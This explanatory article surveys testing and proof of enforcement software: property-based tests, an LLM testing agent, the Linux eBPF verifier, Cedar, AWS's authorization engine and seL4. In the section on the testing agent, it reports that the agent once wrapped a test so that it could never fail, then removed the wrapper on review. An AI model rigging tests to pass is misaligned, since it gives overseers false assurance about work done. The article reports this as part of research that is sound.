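The larger machine of Hriţcu and colleagues has registers, memory that programs can request while running, and labels that programs can inspect. Comparing final results missed many of the bugs planted in it. Checking the single-step conditions throughout a longer run found every bug, in 60 milliseconds on average.

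### Property-based tests in ordinary Python code

These experiments had advantages that most software projects lack. The rule was known exactly, the test could read the machine's whole state, and specialists tuned the generators.

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis, the most popular Python library for property-based testing. For 40 projects, they ran the test suites against mutations, small code changes that serve as planted bugs. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutations as the average unit test, which typically checks one example chosen by the programmer. This per-test comparison leaves out the extra computing time and the work of writing a general rule.

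Of the mutations that the property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. A short run therefore catches most of what these tests can catch, but rare failures need far more inputs. Twenty random tests of five actions would have only a 0.2% chance of exposing the payment gate's overpayment, even with the pool of three identifiers.

Tests that look for exceptions, check types or check whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. This may be because many mutations make a program crash or return the wrong type of data. A faulty enforcement layer may do neither, since a wrong "allow" is the same value as a correct one.

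Property-based tests do not always detect more faults than ordinary ones. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) evaluated a tool that writes property-based tests automatically. On one collection of programs, its tests detected 63.8% of the mutations, 8.6 percentage points more than those of EvoSuite, an established test generator. On another, they detected 48.6%, 2.3 points less than EvoSuite's.

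### An AI agent that writes the rules

The AI agent that reported the false Easter bug has instructions to test only rules that a package should satisfy according to its code or documentation, and to judge whether a failure is a real bug before reporting it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran the agent with the language model Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They picked 30 of the packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded.

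The agent's 984 reports included a bug in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones. In a library for Amazon's cloud, a function that should split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent found this by testing whether the chunks add up to the original dictionary. The maintainers of both packages accepted a fix.

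In the team's sample of 50 reports, 56% were valid and 44% were false alarms. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for false alarms runs from 30% to 58%. Only 32% of the reports were both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The shares for all 984 reports may be worse, because the team drew its sample from the 80% that the model scored highest. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

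A better scoring method made the reports more useful. Of the 21 reports that received full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth sending. The whole experiment cost $5,474 in model fees, or about $10 per valid bug if 56% of all the reports are valid.

These figures describe the failures that the agent reported. They don't show how many bugs it missed, since nobody knows how many the packages contain. A passing test can also be useless. Maaz and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had wrapped a test in code that caught every error, so the test could not fail. When the agent reviewed its work, it removed the wrapper, and the test exposed a bug. A direct way to check whether a test can fail is to plant a bug that breaks the rule it checks.

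### Planted bugs and unknown ones

*Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, measures them with planted bugs. The usual alternative is code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, but tests with higher coverage do not always find more bugs. Researchers plant Etna's bugs by hand to make sure each one breaks the tested rule. Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* that automatic changes to the code may not break the rule, so they instead altered a function's output to violate it and checked whether the test failed.

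According to *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023), several studies have found that a test suite's results on mutations reliably predict its results on the vast majority of high-priority real bugs, though not every real bug resembles a mutation. This is good enough for comparing two test suites, but less reassuring for an enforcement layer, because an attacker needs only one bug that the tests miss.

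A test that misses a planted bug has a blind spot, but finding all 14 planted bugs does not establish a detection rate for unknown ones, because the 14 are not a random sample of designers' mistakes. Most are missing labels and missing checks, which the researchers already knew to look for. The researchers also tuned their generators by measuring how fast the generators found planted bugs, so an unexpected bug would probably take longer to find. Planting bugs in the machine's rules also cannot reveal a leak that the tested property permits, such as a crash that depends on a secret.

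Later proofs provide some evidence about whether the tests caught mistakes that nobody had planted. For a variant of the simple machine, proving the single-step property revealed no bugs that the tests had missed. For the larger machine, Hriţcu and colleagues used tests to work out the rules and then proved noninterference in Rocq. The proof revealed no errors in the rules, but it did reveal a serious flaw in the definition of which stacks look the same to the observer. The tests had missed this flaw because of an error in the stack generator.

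The researchers also showed how a generator can hide such a mistake. When one definition was wrong and the generator produced only stacks whose labels followed a certain order, the single-step test missed the mistake. A test of longer runs found it, because the machine itself produced the stacks that the generator had left out.

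## The Linux eBPF verifier: a safety checker in use without a full proof

The machine that Hriţcu and colleagues tested was a research design, but many companies rely on the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which has a comparable task. eBPF is a part of Linux that lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic, measure performance or control access. A program inside the kernel could in principle read or overwrite any memory, so the verifier examines each program first and accepts or rejects it.

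Schneider's monitor watches a single run and stops it if necessary, whereas the eBPF verifier has to decide in advance about every possible run of a program. According to *BRF* (2023), a paper on an eBPF fuzzer, the verifier mainly has to prevent programs that never end, invalid jumps, invalid memory access and leaks of sensitive kernel data. *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (Sun and Su, 2024) puts its size at about 20,000 lines of code. Unlike the seL4 kernel, the verifier has no full proof. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) calls such a proof an open research problem and a huge undertaking, because the verifier supports so many features and changes so much with every kernel release.

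### Ranges instead of values

The verifier can't try a program on every possible input, so it calculates with ranges of values. An eBPF program has eleven registers, each holding a 64-bit number. For each register, the verifier records whether it contains an ordinary number or a pointer (a memory address), and which values are possible.

Suppose a program reads one byte from a network packet. The byte's range is [0, 255]. If the program continues only when the byte is less than 10, the range on that path shrinks to [0, 9]. The program may use the byte as a position in a table of ten entries on that path, because every number in the range is a valid position.

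This reasoning works only if the ranges are sound, meaning that every value a register can really have lies inside its recorded range. Let f be an operation such as addition, and let g be the verifier's rule for calculating the new range from the old ones. The rule is sound if, for all ranges A and B and all numbers x and y,

if x is in A and y is in B, then f(x, y) is in g(A, B).

This is an inductive step, as in the payment gate proof.

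The obvious rule for addition is to add the lower bounds and add the upper bounds. For [3, 5] and [10, 20], it correctly gives [13, 25]. But registers have a limited size. An 8-bit register, for example, stores numbers from 0 to 255 and wraps around after that, so 256 becomes 0. If two such registers both have the range [100, 250], the lower bounds add up to 200, and the upper bounds add up to 500, which wraps around to 500 − 256 = 244. The rule therefore records [200, 244], which looks valid. But if both registers contain 150, the real sum is 300 − 256 = 44, which is outside that range. The verifier could then accept a memory access that is safe for every number from 200 to 244 but not for 44.

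*Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2023) describes how Linux avoids this. If the addition could overflow, the verifier records the full range, which would be [0, 255] in the example. This is sound because every possible value lies in that range, but it loses all information about the sum. If the program then uses the sum to access a small table, the verifier will reject the program unless it checks the sum first.

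Sound rules can therefore reject safe programs. *Keel* (2026) attributes some of these rejections to the verifier's ranges not recording how registers relate to each other. For instance, if x and y are always equal and both have the range [0, 9], x − y is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives [−9, 9]. Some research projects let users supply a proof of safety with a program in such cases. The kernel then has to check that proof, and *Keel* reports that existing code for this skipped some steps, reading the premises but accepting the user's conclusion without verifying it.

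### An automatic proof of the range rules

The Linux verifier keeps five records of each number's possible values. Four are ranges, one for each combination of signed or unsigned and 64 or 32 bits. The fifth records which individual bits are known. Combining the records can narrow the possible values further. For example, if the range is [5, 8] and the last two bits are known to be 0, the number must be 8, the only multiple of 4 in that range.

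The code that maintains the five records had about 2,100 lines in version 5.19 of the kernel, and several well-known vulnerabilities came from it. It passes information between records in the middle of its calculations, so proving the rules for each record separately isn't enough. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a tool, Agni, that handles all five at once. For each eBPF instruction, Agni translates the verifier's C code into a logical formula. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, to look for a counterexample. A counterexample would be a set of inputs that fit their records but produce a result that does not fit its own. If the solver shows that no counterexample exists, the rule is sound for all inputs.

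Agni covers 36 instructions, 16 of them arithmetic or logical and 20 of them jumps. The jumps matter because the verifier narrows its ranges after a comparison, as in the byte example. Multiplication is missing because its formula was too hard for the solver.

At first, Agni reported many of the rules as unsound. It had allowed the five records to start in any combination that at least one number fits, including combinations that may never occur in practice. The payment gate proof had the same problem when its invariant was too weak. The verifier ends each of these calculations with a common step that reconciles the five records, so Vishwanathan and colleagues assumed that all inputs had already gone through this step. The assumption also holds at the start of a program, when each register is either completely unknown or exactly known, because the step leaves such records unchanged. With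 this assumption, Agni proved the covered rules of version 5.19 sound.

The researchers checked 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19 and found 27 previously unknown bugs in the older ones. Unrelated code changes had since removed them. To test whether a bug could affect a real program, Agni searched for a short eBPF program in which a register's actual value contradicts the verifier's records. In about 97% of cases, it found one with at most three instructions.

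### Tests with values from real runs

Fuzz tests have trouble finding this kind of bug. A fuzzer detects crashes and kernel warnings, but *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) points out that usually nothing visible happens when the verifier wrongly accepts a program. A tester needs another way to recognize a wrong decision.

Sun and Su found a way to test the verifier that needs no separate specification. Their tool runs a program that the verifier has accepted and notes the values in its registers. It then adds code that performs a forbidden operation if the registers hold exactly these values, and submits the new program to the verifier. The values occurred in a real run, so a correct verifier has to treat the forbidden operation as possible and reject the program. If the verifier accepts it, its records of possible register values must exclude a value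 that occurs.

One of the bugs appeared when a program stored −1 in a 64-bit slot of its memory. The verifier converted the value to an unsigned 32-bit number and recorded 4,294,967,295. It therefore treated a trap for −1 as unreachable and accepted the program. The developers fixed the bug by removing the conversion.

Within a month, the method found 15 previously unknown logic bugs, and kernel developers had fixed 10 of them by publication. Two of the 15 could give a user with limited rights full control of the computer, and one of these was four years old. The conversion bug was in the code that handles writes to memory, which Agni does not check. But Sun and Su also found bugs in the range analysis that earlier work had verified. They note that a checked specification may be incomplete or differ from the code.

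The trap can detect only values that occur in a test run, so the method cannot prove that the verifier is sound. It does cover parts of the verifier for which nobody has written a specification. *Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier with Structured and Sanitized Program* (2024) describes a similar method. Its tool generates programs likely to pass the verifier and adds checks that detect errors when the programs run. It found 11 previously unknown vulnerabilities in eBPF, including six bugs in the verifier's decisions.

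Paul Chaignon, an engineer at Isovalent, has proposed building such a check into the kernel. When the check is on, the kernel would save the verifier's records and warn whenever a running program has a value outside them. Ordinary fuzzers could then find such bugs, because they already detect kernel warnings.

### The compilers that run after the check

After the verifier accepts a program, a just-in-time compiler in the kernel usually translates it into instructions for the computer's processor. Each type of processor needs its own compiler. The verifier checks the program only before this translation, so a translation error can make an accepted program unsafe.

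*Eliminating bugs in BPF JITs using automated formal verification* (Nelson, 2020) reports more than 30 new bugs in the BPF compilers for five types of processor. Nelson found them with Serval, a tool that automatically checks code against a specification. Nelson and three colleagues then developed Jitterbug, which adds a precise specification of correct translation. Because the compilers translate one instruction at a time, the proof can also take each instruction separately and show that its translation has the same effect as the original.

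With Jitterbug, the team wrote and verified a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors. The team also found and fixed 16 previously unknown bugs in five other compilers, according to *Applying formal methods to BPF just-in-time compilers in the Linux kernel* (Nelson, 2020). Some of these may be among the 30 or more that Nelson had reported earlier. Linux adopted both the new compiler and the fixes. *Specification and verification in the field* (Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a verified component can be built inside a large unverified system. The guarantee still depends on the verifier, because if it accepts an unsafe program, a correct compiler will produce an equally unsafe translation.

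### Attempted proofs as a way to find bugs

*Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2026, compares four ways to find logic bugs with a language model. It defines logic bugs as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause a crash, which is why fuzzers miss most of the eBPF verifier's mistakes.

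For the comparison, the researchers took 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in a database, an image library and two compression tools. They gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code without the fixes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). The model had three attempts per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. A bug counted as found if an input gave different results in the old and fixed versions. In half of the experiment the model had to work out which rule the code should obey, and in the other half the researchers supplied the rule.

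| Method | What the model does | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | Tries to prove that the code obeys the rule | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | Directs a tool that calculates which inputs lead to which results | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | Helps to set up a fuzz test | 0 | 1 |

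The figure of 13 for symbolic execution overstates what the method contributed. The model found these bugs by reading the code, and the tool confirmed only two of them.

An informal proof is an argument in ordinary language. It can reveal bugs because the model has to explain, case by case, why the code obeys the rule, and the explanation fails where the code is wrong. The proof for the faulty payment gate failed in this way at the cancel action. The method depends heavily on having the right rule, as the difference between 8 and 21 shows.

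The soundness rule for the eBPF verifier is already available, which may be one reason the method worked so well there. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that attempted proofs led Anthropic to more than 100 soundness bugs in the verifier. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, gives the same figure and adds that the kernel developers have received all the reports and have been releasing fixes in recent months. Neither says how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit.

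At least one was serious, because it could let a local user gain more privileges. The verifier has a rule that certain pointers are never zero. It wrongly applied this rule to 32-bit comparisons, although half of a 64-bit address can be zero when the whole address is not, so it accepted programs with an unsafe memory access. According to Antipov, the bug had been there since 2020, so version 5.19, released in 2022, presumably contained it. Agni's proof covers the possible values of numbers and not this rule for pointers, so the bug does not contradict it.

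An informal proof that succeeds is much weaker evidence that the code is correct than a failed one is that it has a bug. A failed step can lead to an input that anyone can run to confirm the bug, but a successful proof may contain a gap because no program checks its argument. By contrast, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs that Claude produced for 123 open-source libraries.

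With code review and no rule supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The comparison is small, and Antipov notes that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. Memorization may therefore explain part of the progress between models, but it cannot explain the discovery of verifier bugs that nobody had reported before.

### The rest of the kernel

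The verifier is only a small part of Linux, and a flaw elsewhere in the kernel can also give an attacker full control. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reported that one run of the company's automated system confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let a local user gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model fees, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). If a company runs a gate for AI agents on Linux, the kernel is part of the gate's trusted computing base, because someone who controls the kernel can change the gate's memory or switch the gate off.

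## Two Amazon authorization engines: proved models and tested code

The eBPF verifier grew for years without a full specification. Developers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, wrote full specifications for two authorization engines and connected each specification to the running code in a different way. For Cedar, an open-source language for access policies, they proved theorems about a model and used random tests to compare the model with the production code. For the engine that checks requests to AWS itself, they proved that the program matches its specification, then compared its answers with the old engine's on live traffic.

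### Permit and forbid rules in Cedar

An application that uses Cedar sends each request to the Cedar engine, which allows or denies it under policies that the application's developers have written. A company might use these two policies for its documents:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal in Team::"interns", action, resource)
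when { resource.confidential };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what they want to access. The first policy lets people read documents they own. The second forbids interns from doing anything with confidential documents. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does.

| Request | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Decision |
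|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, an employee, reads her own confidential document | Yes | No | Allow |
| Ben, an intern, reads his own ordinary document | Yes | No | Allow |
| Ben reads his own confidential document | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Ana reads Ben's ordinary document | No | No | Deny |

A typo in a policy can give someone access they shouldn't have. Suppose someone misspells "confidential" as "confidental" in the forbid policy. Documents have no attribute with that name, so evaluating the policy produces an error, and Cedar ignores policies that produce errors. Only the permit policy still applies, so Ben can now read his confidential document. To catch such mistakes in advance, Cedar has a validator that compares the policies with a schema, which describes the application's types of users, resources and attributes.

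### Theorems about a small model

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, call their method verification-guided development. They modelled Cedar's authorization engine and validator in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved theorems about the model. They wrote the production version separately in Rust. The production code is longer than the model (15,693 lines compared with 1,673), partly because it includes optimizations, detailed error messages and a parser, which reads the text of a policy.

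To decide a request, the model collects the set F of matching forbid policies and the set P of matching permit policies. The decision is

allow if F is empty and P is not empty, and otherwise deny.

Several theorems follow almost directly. If any forbid policy matches, F is not empty, so the model denies the request whatever the permit policies are. The Lean proof of this theorem has only three steps. If no permit policy matches, P is empty and the model also denies the request. Reordering or duplicating policies does not change the decision.

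Validator soundness was much harder to prove, and the validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. The theorem is that if the validator accepts a policy, and the request and data fit the schema, evaluating the policy never causes a type error. This rules out the misspelled attribute. The team also proved that the engine can safely skip policies that cannot apply to a request, and that every function in the model eventually finishes, a liveness property.

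Trying to prove these theorems exposed four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that a recursive function, one that calls itself, finishes, and the team found this bug while writing that proof. It found the other three during the soundness proof. The first Cedar model was in Dafny, another language for verified programs. Cedar's developers proposed the move to Lean because it is better suited to proofs about a whole language.

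The team decided not to verify the production code, so it needed random tests to connect the model to the Rust code. It could have written the whole engine in Lean and translated it to C, but few programmers know Lean, and the generated C would have been hard to debug. It could also have tried to verify the Rust code, but the available tools supported too little of the language and its standard library.

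### One differential test, step by step

One bug that the tests found concerned internet addresses. The Rust engine accepted octal numbers, which use only the digits 0 to 7, in IPv4 addresses, and the model did not. Such addresses are risky because some programs read 010 as the octal way to write 8, while others read it as 10. A test that exposes this difference could go as follows:

1. The generator invents a schema with users and documents.
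2. It creates a few users and documents that fit the schema.
3. It writes a policy that permits a request if 010.0.0.1 is an IPv4 address.
4. It creates a request in which one of the users asks to read one of the documents.
5. The Rust engine accepts the address, so the policy matches and the answer is "allow".
6. The Lean model rejects the address. The policy produces an error, the model ignores it, and the answer is "deny".
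7. The test compares the two answers and reports the difference.

The order of the first four steps matters because if the generator created policies, data and requests independently, most policies would refer to users or attributes that don't exist, and the tests would mainly check how the engine handles errors. To test error handling, the team uses a second generator that can produce conditions with type errors.

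Even with the better generator, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". These conditions tested almost nothing, although the tests executed every line of the relevant code. The team added a generator that produces more varied expressions, which cut the share to 9.7%.

The model has to be fast because every test runs it. It took a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust engine. In 2024 the tests ran for six hours a day on each property, enough for millions of inputs in most cases. Käldström (2026), in *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, reports that the nightly runs take about 12 hours and that the project releases a new version only if the tests pass.

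When the two answers differ, someone still has to find out which one is wrong. In one case the model was wrong because it rejected the valid IPv6 address "::". In another, the two versions measured string length differently. The letter é, for instance, is one character but usually takes two bytes. The team removed the length function from the language because it would have confused users.

### Bugs the tests found and missed

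The tests found 21 bugs by the time of the 2024 paper. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, an earlier poster on the project, gives 25 for differential tests alone, but the paper lists each of its 21 individually:

| What the test checks | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The Rust engine and the model make the same decision | 6 |
| The Rust validator and the model give the same verdict | 4 |
| Printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy | 6 |
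| The same, after the formatter has tidied the policy | 2 |
| A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error | 3 |

Comparisons with the model found ten of these bugs, and property-based tests of the Rust code alone found the other 11. Eight of those 11 were in the parser, printer and formatter, which have no model. The other three were violations of validator soundness, which the tests found before the team had finished the soundness proof.

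None of the 21 bugs was in the rule for combining permit and forbid policies. A separate test compared the two versions on sets of several policies without conditions and found no differences. The six wrong decisions came from details such as IP addresses, string lengths and function names.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed, three for each of these reasons:

| Why the tests missed them | Bugs |
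|---|---|
| The generator did not produce an input that triggers the bug | The Rust engine evaluated "in" incorrectly. It accepted an invalid decimal number written as text. The validator ran forever on certain inputs. |
| The generator produced only well-formed inputs | The parser crashed on some malformed policies. It accepted others that it should have rejected. The schema reader accepted unknown attributes. |
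| No test called the function in question | Filling in a policy template could cause a crash. Some policies could not be converted to the JSON data format. The validator checked policies made from templates incorrectly. |

Both counts include the endless loop in the validator, because the proof exposed it and the tests did not. Käldström's talk repeats the figures of 21 and nine.

The faulty "in" operator is the most worrying of the nine for an enforcement layer. In the example above, "in" determines whether Ben belongs to the interns. If the Rust engine wrongly returned false for that check, it would not apply the forbid policy and would let him read the confidential document, even though the theorem that a matching forbid always overrides any permit would still be true of the model.

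### Faults in the code around the engine

In 2026, several security advisories concerned software that connects Cedar to applications. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes a flaw in an add-on for Express, a framework for web servers. The add-on converts each web request into an authorization request for Cedar. Suppose only administrators may list all users at the address /users, but anyone who is logged in may view a single user at /users/{id}. A logged-in attacker could request /users/?x=1. The add-on treated "?x=1" as a user's identifier and sent Cedar a request to view that user. Cedar correctly allowed it, but Express selects which code to run without using the part after the question mark, so it returned the full list.

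Another fault was in the library that connects Java applications to the Rust engine. The library sends data to the engine as JSON, in which a special key marks a reference to a user or resource. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) explains that the library did not stop ordinary data from using this key. If an attacker could choose the keys in a record, the engine might treat the record as a user. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) reports that the library also failed to escape special characters when it turned values into policy text, so input could inject new policy text.

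Programmers have also rewritten the engine in Go. Käldström says the project's millions of test cases made this feasible. Those tests compare decisions, but the Go version also needs code to read JSON. Aikido (2026), a security company, reports that this code mistook some records for references to users or resources and dropped the rest of their contents, which could lead to wrong decisions.

These faults would not contradict any theorem about Cedar, because in each case the engine received the wrong question or the wrong data.

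### SymCert and mistakes in a customer's policies

The theorems about Cedar hold for every set of policies, including bad ones. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application. Its original policy lets people view photos they own and lets everyone view PNG and JPG files that are not private. To make the policy easier to read, a developer splits it into three. One permits owners to view their photos, one permits everyone to view PNG and JPG files, and one forbids access to private photos.

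The new version looks equivalent, but it locks owners out of their own private photos, because a matching forbid always wins. Let o mean that the person owns the photo, i that it is a PNG or JPG file, and p that it is private. The two versions allow a request if

old: o or (i and not p)

new: (o or i) and not p

The results differ exactly when o and p are both true. In that case the old version allows the request, and the new one denies it. The developer can fix the new version by removing the forbid policy and adding "unless the photo is private" to the policy for PNG and JPG files.

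A person could check all eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions by hand, but real policies also involve text, numbers and nested groups, so there are far too many possible requests to list. AWS's analysis tool translates both versions into logical formulas and has a solver search for a request that only one of them allows. If the solver proves there is none, the versions are equivalent. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that the designers restricted the language so that this translation could be exact.

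A mistake in the translation could make the tool approve a bad policy. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) therefore presents a framework in Lean for building analyses with machine-checked proofs of soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if the analysis reports that a rule holds, no possible request violates it. Completeness means that every violation it reports is real. Both theorems assume that the solver works correctly.

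The central proof is that the translation preserves the meaning of a policy. Let e be the condition of a policy, and let s be a request and its data with some values left blank. C(e, s) is the formula that the translation produces. Let I be a way to fill in the blanks. Torlak proved two simpler facts and combined them:

I(C(e, s)) = C(e, I(s)) = eval(e, I(s))

The first equality means that filling in the blanks before or after the translation gives the same result. The second means that once no blanks are left, the translation gives the same answer as Cedar's own evaluation. The two facts are easier to prove separately, and the lemmas can be reused for the rest of the framework. An earlier attempt to prove everything at once in Dafny had grown to about 8,000 lines for only part of the language, and the proofs were hard to maintain.

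A solver's counterexample covers infinitely many possible users and resources, and it may contain impossible relationships, such as a category that belongs to itself. The customer needs a finite example that could occur. SymCert keeps the parts that matter to the policies and removes impossible relationships from the rest. The proof shows that the resulting example still violates the rule.

The framework's models took 158 hours of work and its proofs took 505. Torlak reports that five later analyses, including checks for equivalence and for policies that deny everything, took less than an hour to write and seven hours to prove. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications, mostly redundant policies whose requests another policy already covered. The service that AWS runs for such analyses uses a Rust version, which daily random tests compare with the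 proved Lean version. As with the Cedar engine, the proofs therefore don't cover the production code itself.

### A new engine for all of AWS

The second engine decides whether to allow requests to more than 200 AWS services, about a billion times per second. As in Cedar, an explicit "deny" overrides any "allow", and a request that no policy allows is denied. The old engine was a Java program about ten years old. AWS wanted to change it faster without accidentally changing any customer's access. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how they replaced it over four years in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*.

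Amazon's engineers first considered verifying the Java code, but it relied heavily on features that the available tools handled poorly, such as exceptions and data that changes while the program runs. So they decided to write a new engine in Dafny, which lets programmers put specifications, proofs and code in one program. An automatic solver checks most of the proof steps, and programmers add the rest by hand.

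The specification had to describe what the old engine did, so the team derived it from the old code and its documentation. They then proved 52 lemmas about it, including the rule that "deny" overrides "allow". Failing to prove a lemma would have suggested a mistake in the specification or unexpected behaviour in the old engine.

The match between a file name and a pattern shows how the proof connects the specification to fast code. In the pattern photo-*.jpg, the star can stand for any text, including none. The specification tries both possibilities whenever it meets a star. Either the star stands for nothing, and the rest of the pattern must match the text, or the star absorbs one character, and the same pattern must match what remains. This definition is easy to understand, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The production version uses loops and needs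 only quadratic time. The team proved that for every pattern p and every text t,

fast(p, t) = spec(p, t)

The method takes 220 lines, half of which exist only for the proof. Each part of the specification has a fast counterpart with a proof of this kind, and these proofs together form a refinement proof. In total, the team wrote 2,751 lines of production code in Dafny and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard lists, strings and other components behave. The proofs assume these descriptions are correct, so an error in one of them could undermine the result.

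The proofs also took a lot of work to maintain. Small, unrelated changes often made the solver fail on steps it had previously checked, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of unstable steps from 41 to 4, partly by writing longer proofs that left less for the solver to do. The proofs for the part that handles text grew from 300 lines to 1,100 as a result.

AWS runs Java, so the Dafny program had to be translated. The standard translation was slow and hard to read, so the team built its own compiler for a limited part of Dafny. It produced 3,303 lines of Java that resembled hand-written code, so engineers who knew the old engine but not Dafny could review them. Nobody has proved this compiler correct, but the team tested it on randomly generated programs, compared the results with those of the standard compilers, and fixed several bugs. The team also ran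 automatic checks on the Java code, for example to rule out certain crashes.

### A comparison on live traffic

Customers depended on the old engine's actual behavior, so even a perfect proof would not have helped if the specification differed from it. The team began with random tests in the laboratory, generating requests likely to match the policies. After about three person-months, they had found 13 differences between an early specification and the old engine.

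In 2023, the team began running the new engine in shadow mode, in which the old engine still decided every request and the new one calculated its own answer for comparison. The team started with 0.1% of requests and gradually increased the share to 100%. It went through eight versions of the new engine and found seven mismatches, all from mistakes or gaps in the specification. Chakarov and colleagues found no errors in the proofs or tools at this stage.

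One mismatch came from leaving out milliseconds. The team had dropped them to simplify the specification and the proofs, assuming that nobody needed them in a worldwide system where policy changes take seconds to spread, but the old engine used them. If a policy allows access up to 0.5 seconds after noon and a request arrives 0.7 seconds after noon, the old engine denies it, while an engine that drops the milliseconds treats both times as exactly noon and allows it. The proof could not reveal this mistake because the code matched the specification. Other mismatches involved rare cases of pattern matching and the representation of characters.

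The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples, but that is less than 12 days of traffic at Amazon's scale of a billion requests per second. By the 3/N bound, differences could still occur as often as about once every four days. Live traffic reflects ordinary requests far more realistically than any generator, but it may not include the requests an attacker would try.

AWS launched the new engine in 2024 and kept the old one running as the shadow for another month, again without finding a difference. Response times fell by 65% on average, though AWS's *An unexpected discovery* puts the drop at 50%. It also reports that "no one noticed" the switch. The proofs helped the team make the engine faster by letting them check that an optimization left every decision unchanged.

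Like any differential test, the comparison could not reveal mistakes carried over from the old engine into the new specification. The 52 lemmas rule out such a mistake only if it would violate one of them.

### Proofs, tests and wrong policies in each engine

| | Cedar | AWS-wide engine |
|---|---|---|
| Proved about the rules | Seven properties of the Lean model | 52 lemmas about the Dafny specification |
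| Link from the rules to the production program | Random tests of hand-written Rust | Proof that the Dafny program matches the specification |
| Translation of the production program | Ordinary Rust compiler | Tested but unproved compiler from Dafny to Java |
| Comparison with an older engine | None, because Cedar was new | 10¹⁵ samples of live traffic |
| Check of a customer's policies | Separate analysis, proved sound and complete as a model | Separate analysis, sound but not complete |

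Chakarov and colleagues argue that their method provides more assurance that the code matches the specification than Cedar's does. The bugs that Cedar's tests missed partly support this argument. A proof covering all inputs would probably have exposed the faulty "in" operator, since no code with that fault can match the model. But it would not have exposed the crashes on malformed policies unless someone had also specified the parser, and it would not have stopped the Express add-on from sending Cedar the wrong request.

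Cedar's method takes less work and lets programmers write ordinary Rust. A mistaken specification of the AWS kind is also less likely, because Cedar's designers had no old engine to imitate and could decide what the language should do. When the two versions disagreed about text length, the designers could remove the text-length function, whereas AWS could not remove milliseconds without risking a change to customers' access.

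*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) generates machine-checked C code for individual policies, but supports a narrower policy language than Cedar. It concludes that both its approach and Cedar's relocate trust rather than eliminate it.

Neither engine would detect the photo-sharing mistake during a request, because each would correctly apply the forbid policy and deny the owner access. Cedar's analysis would catch the mistake if the developer compared the new policies with the old ones before using them. For AWS-wide policies, a tool called Zelkova processes about a billion queries a day about who can access what. According to Torlak, it is sound but not complete, so it may report problems that cannot occur, and it lacks SymCert's machine-checked proofs. AWS also offers ready-made checks, such as those for policies that open a resource to the public.

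All of these tools need something to compare a policy with. If the original photo policy had already locked owners out, comparing the two versions would have shown that they were equivalent. To find that mistake, the developer would have had to write down separately that owners can always view their own photos.

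## seL4: a kernel proved to enforce access rights

The trusted computing base of both Amazon engines includes an operating system kernel, which runs in the processor's most privileged mode. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first machine-checked proof that the code of a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. Later work proved security properties and extended the proof to machine code.

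seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the code that has to run in privileged mode. Device drivers, file systems and network software run on top of it as ordinary programs. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. The effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

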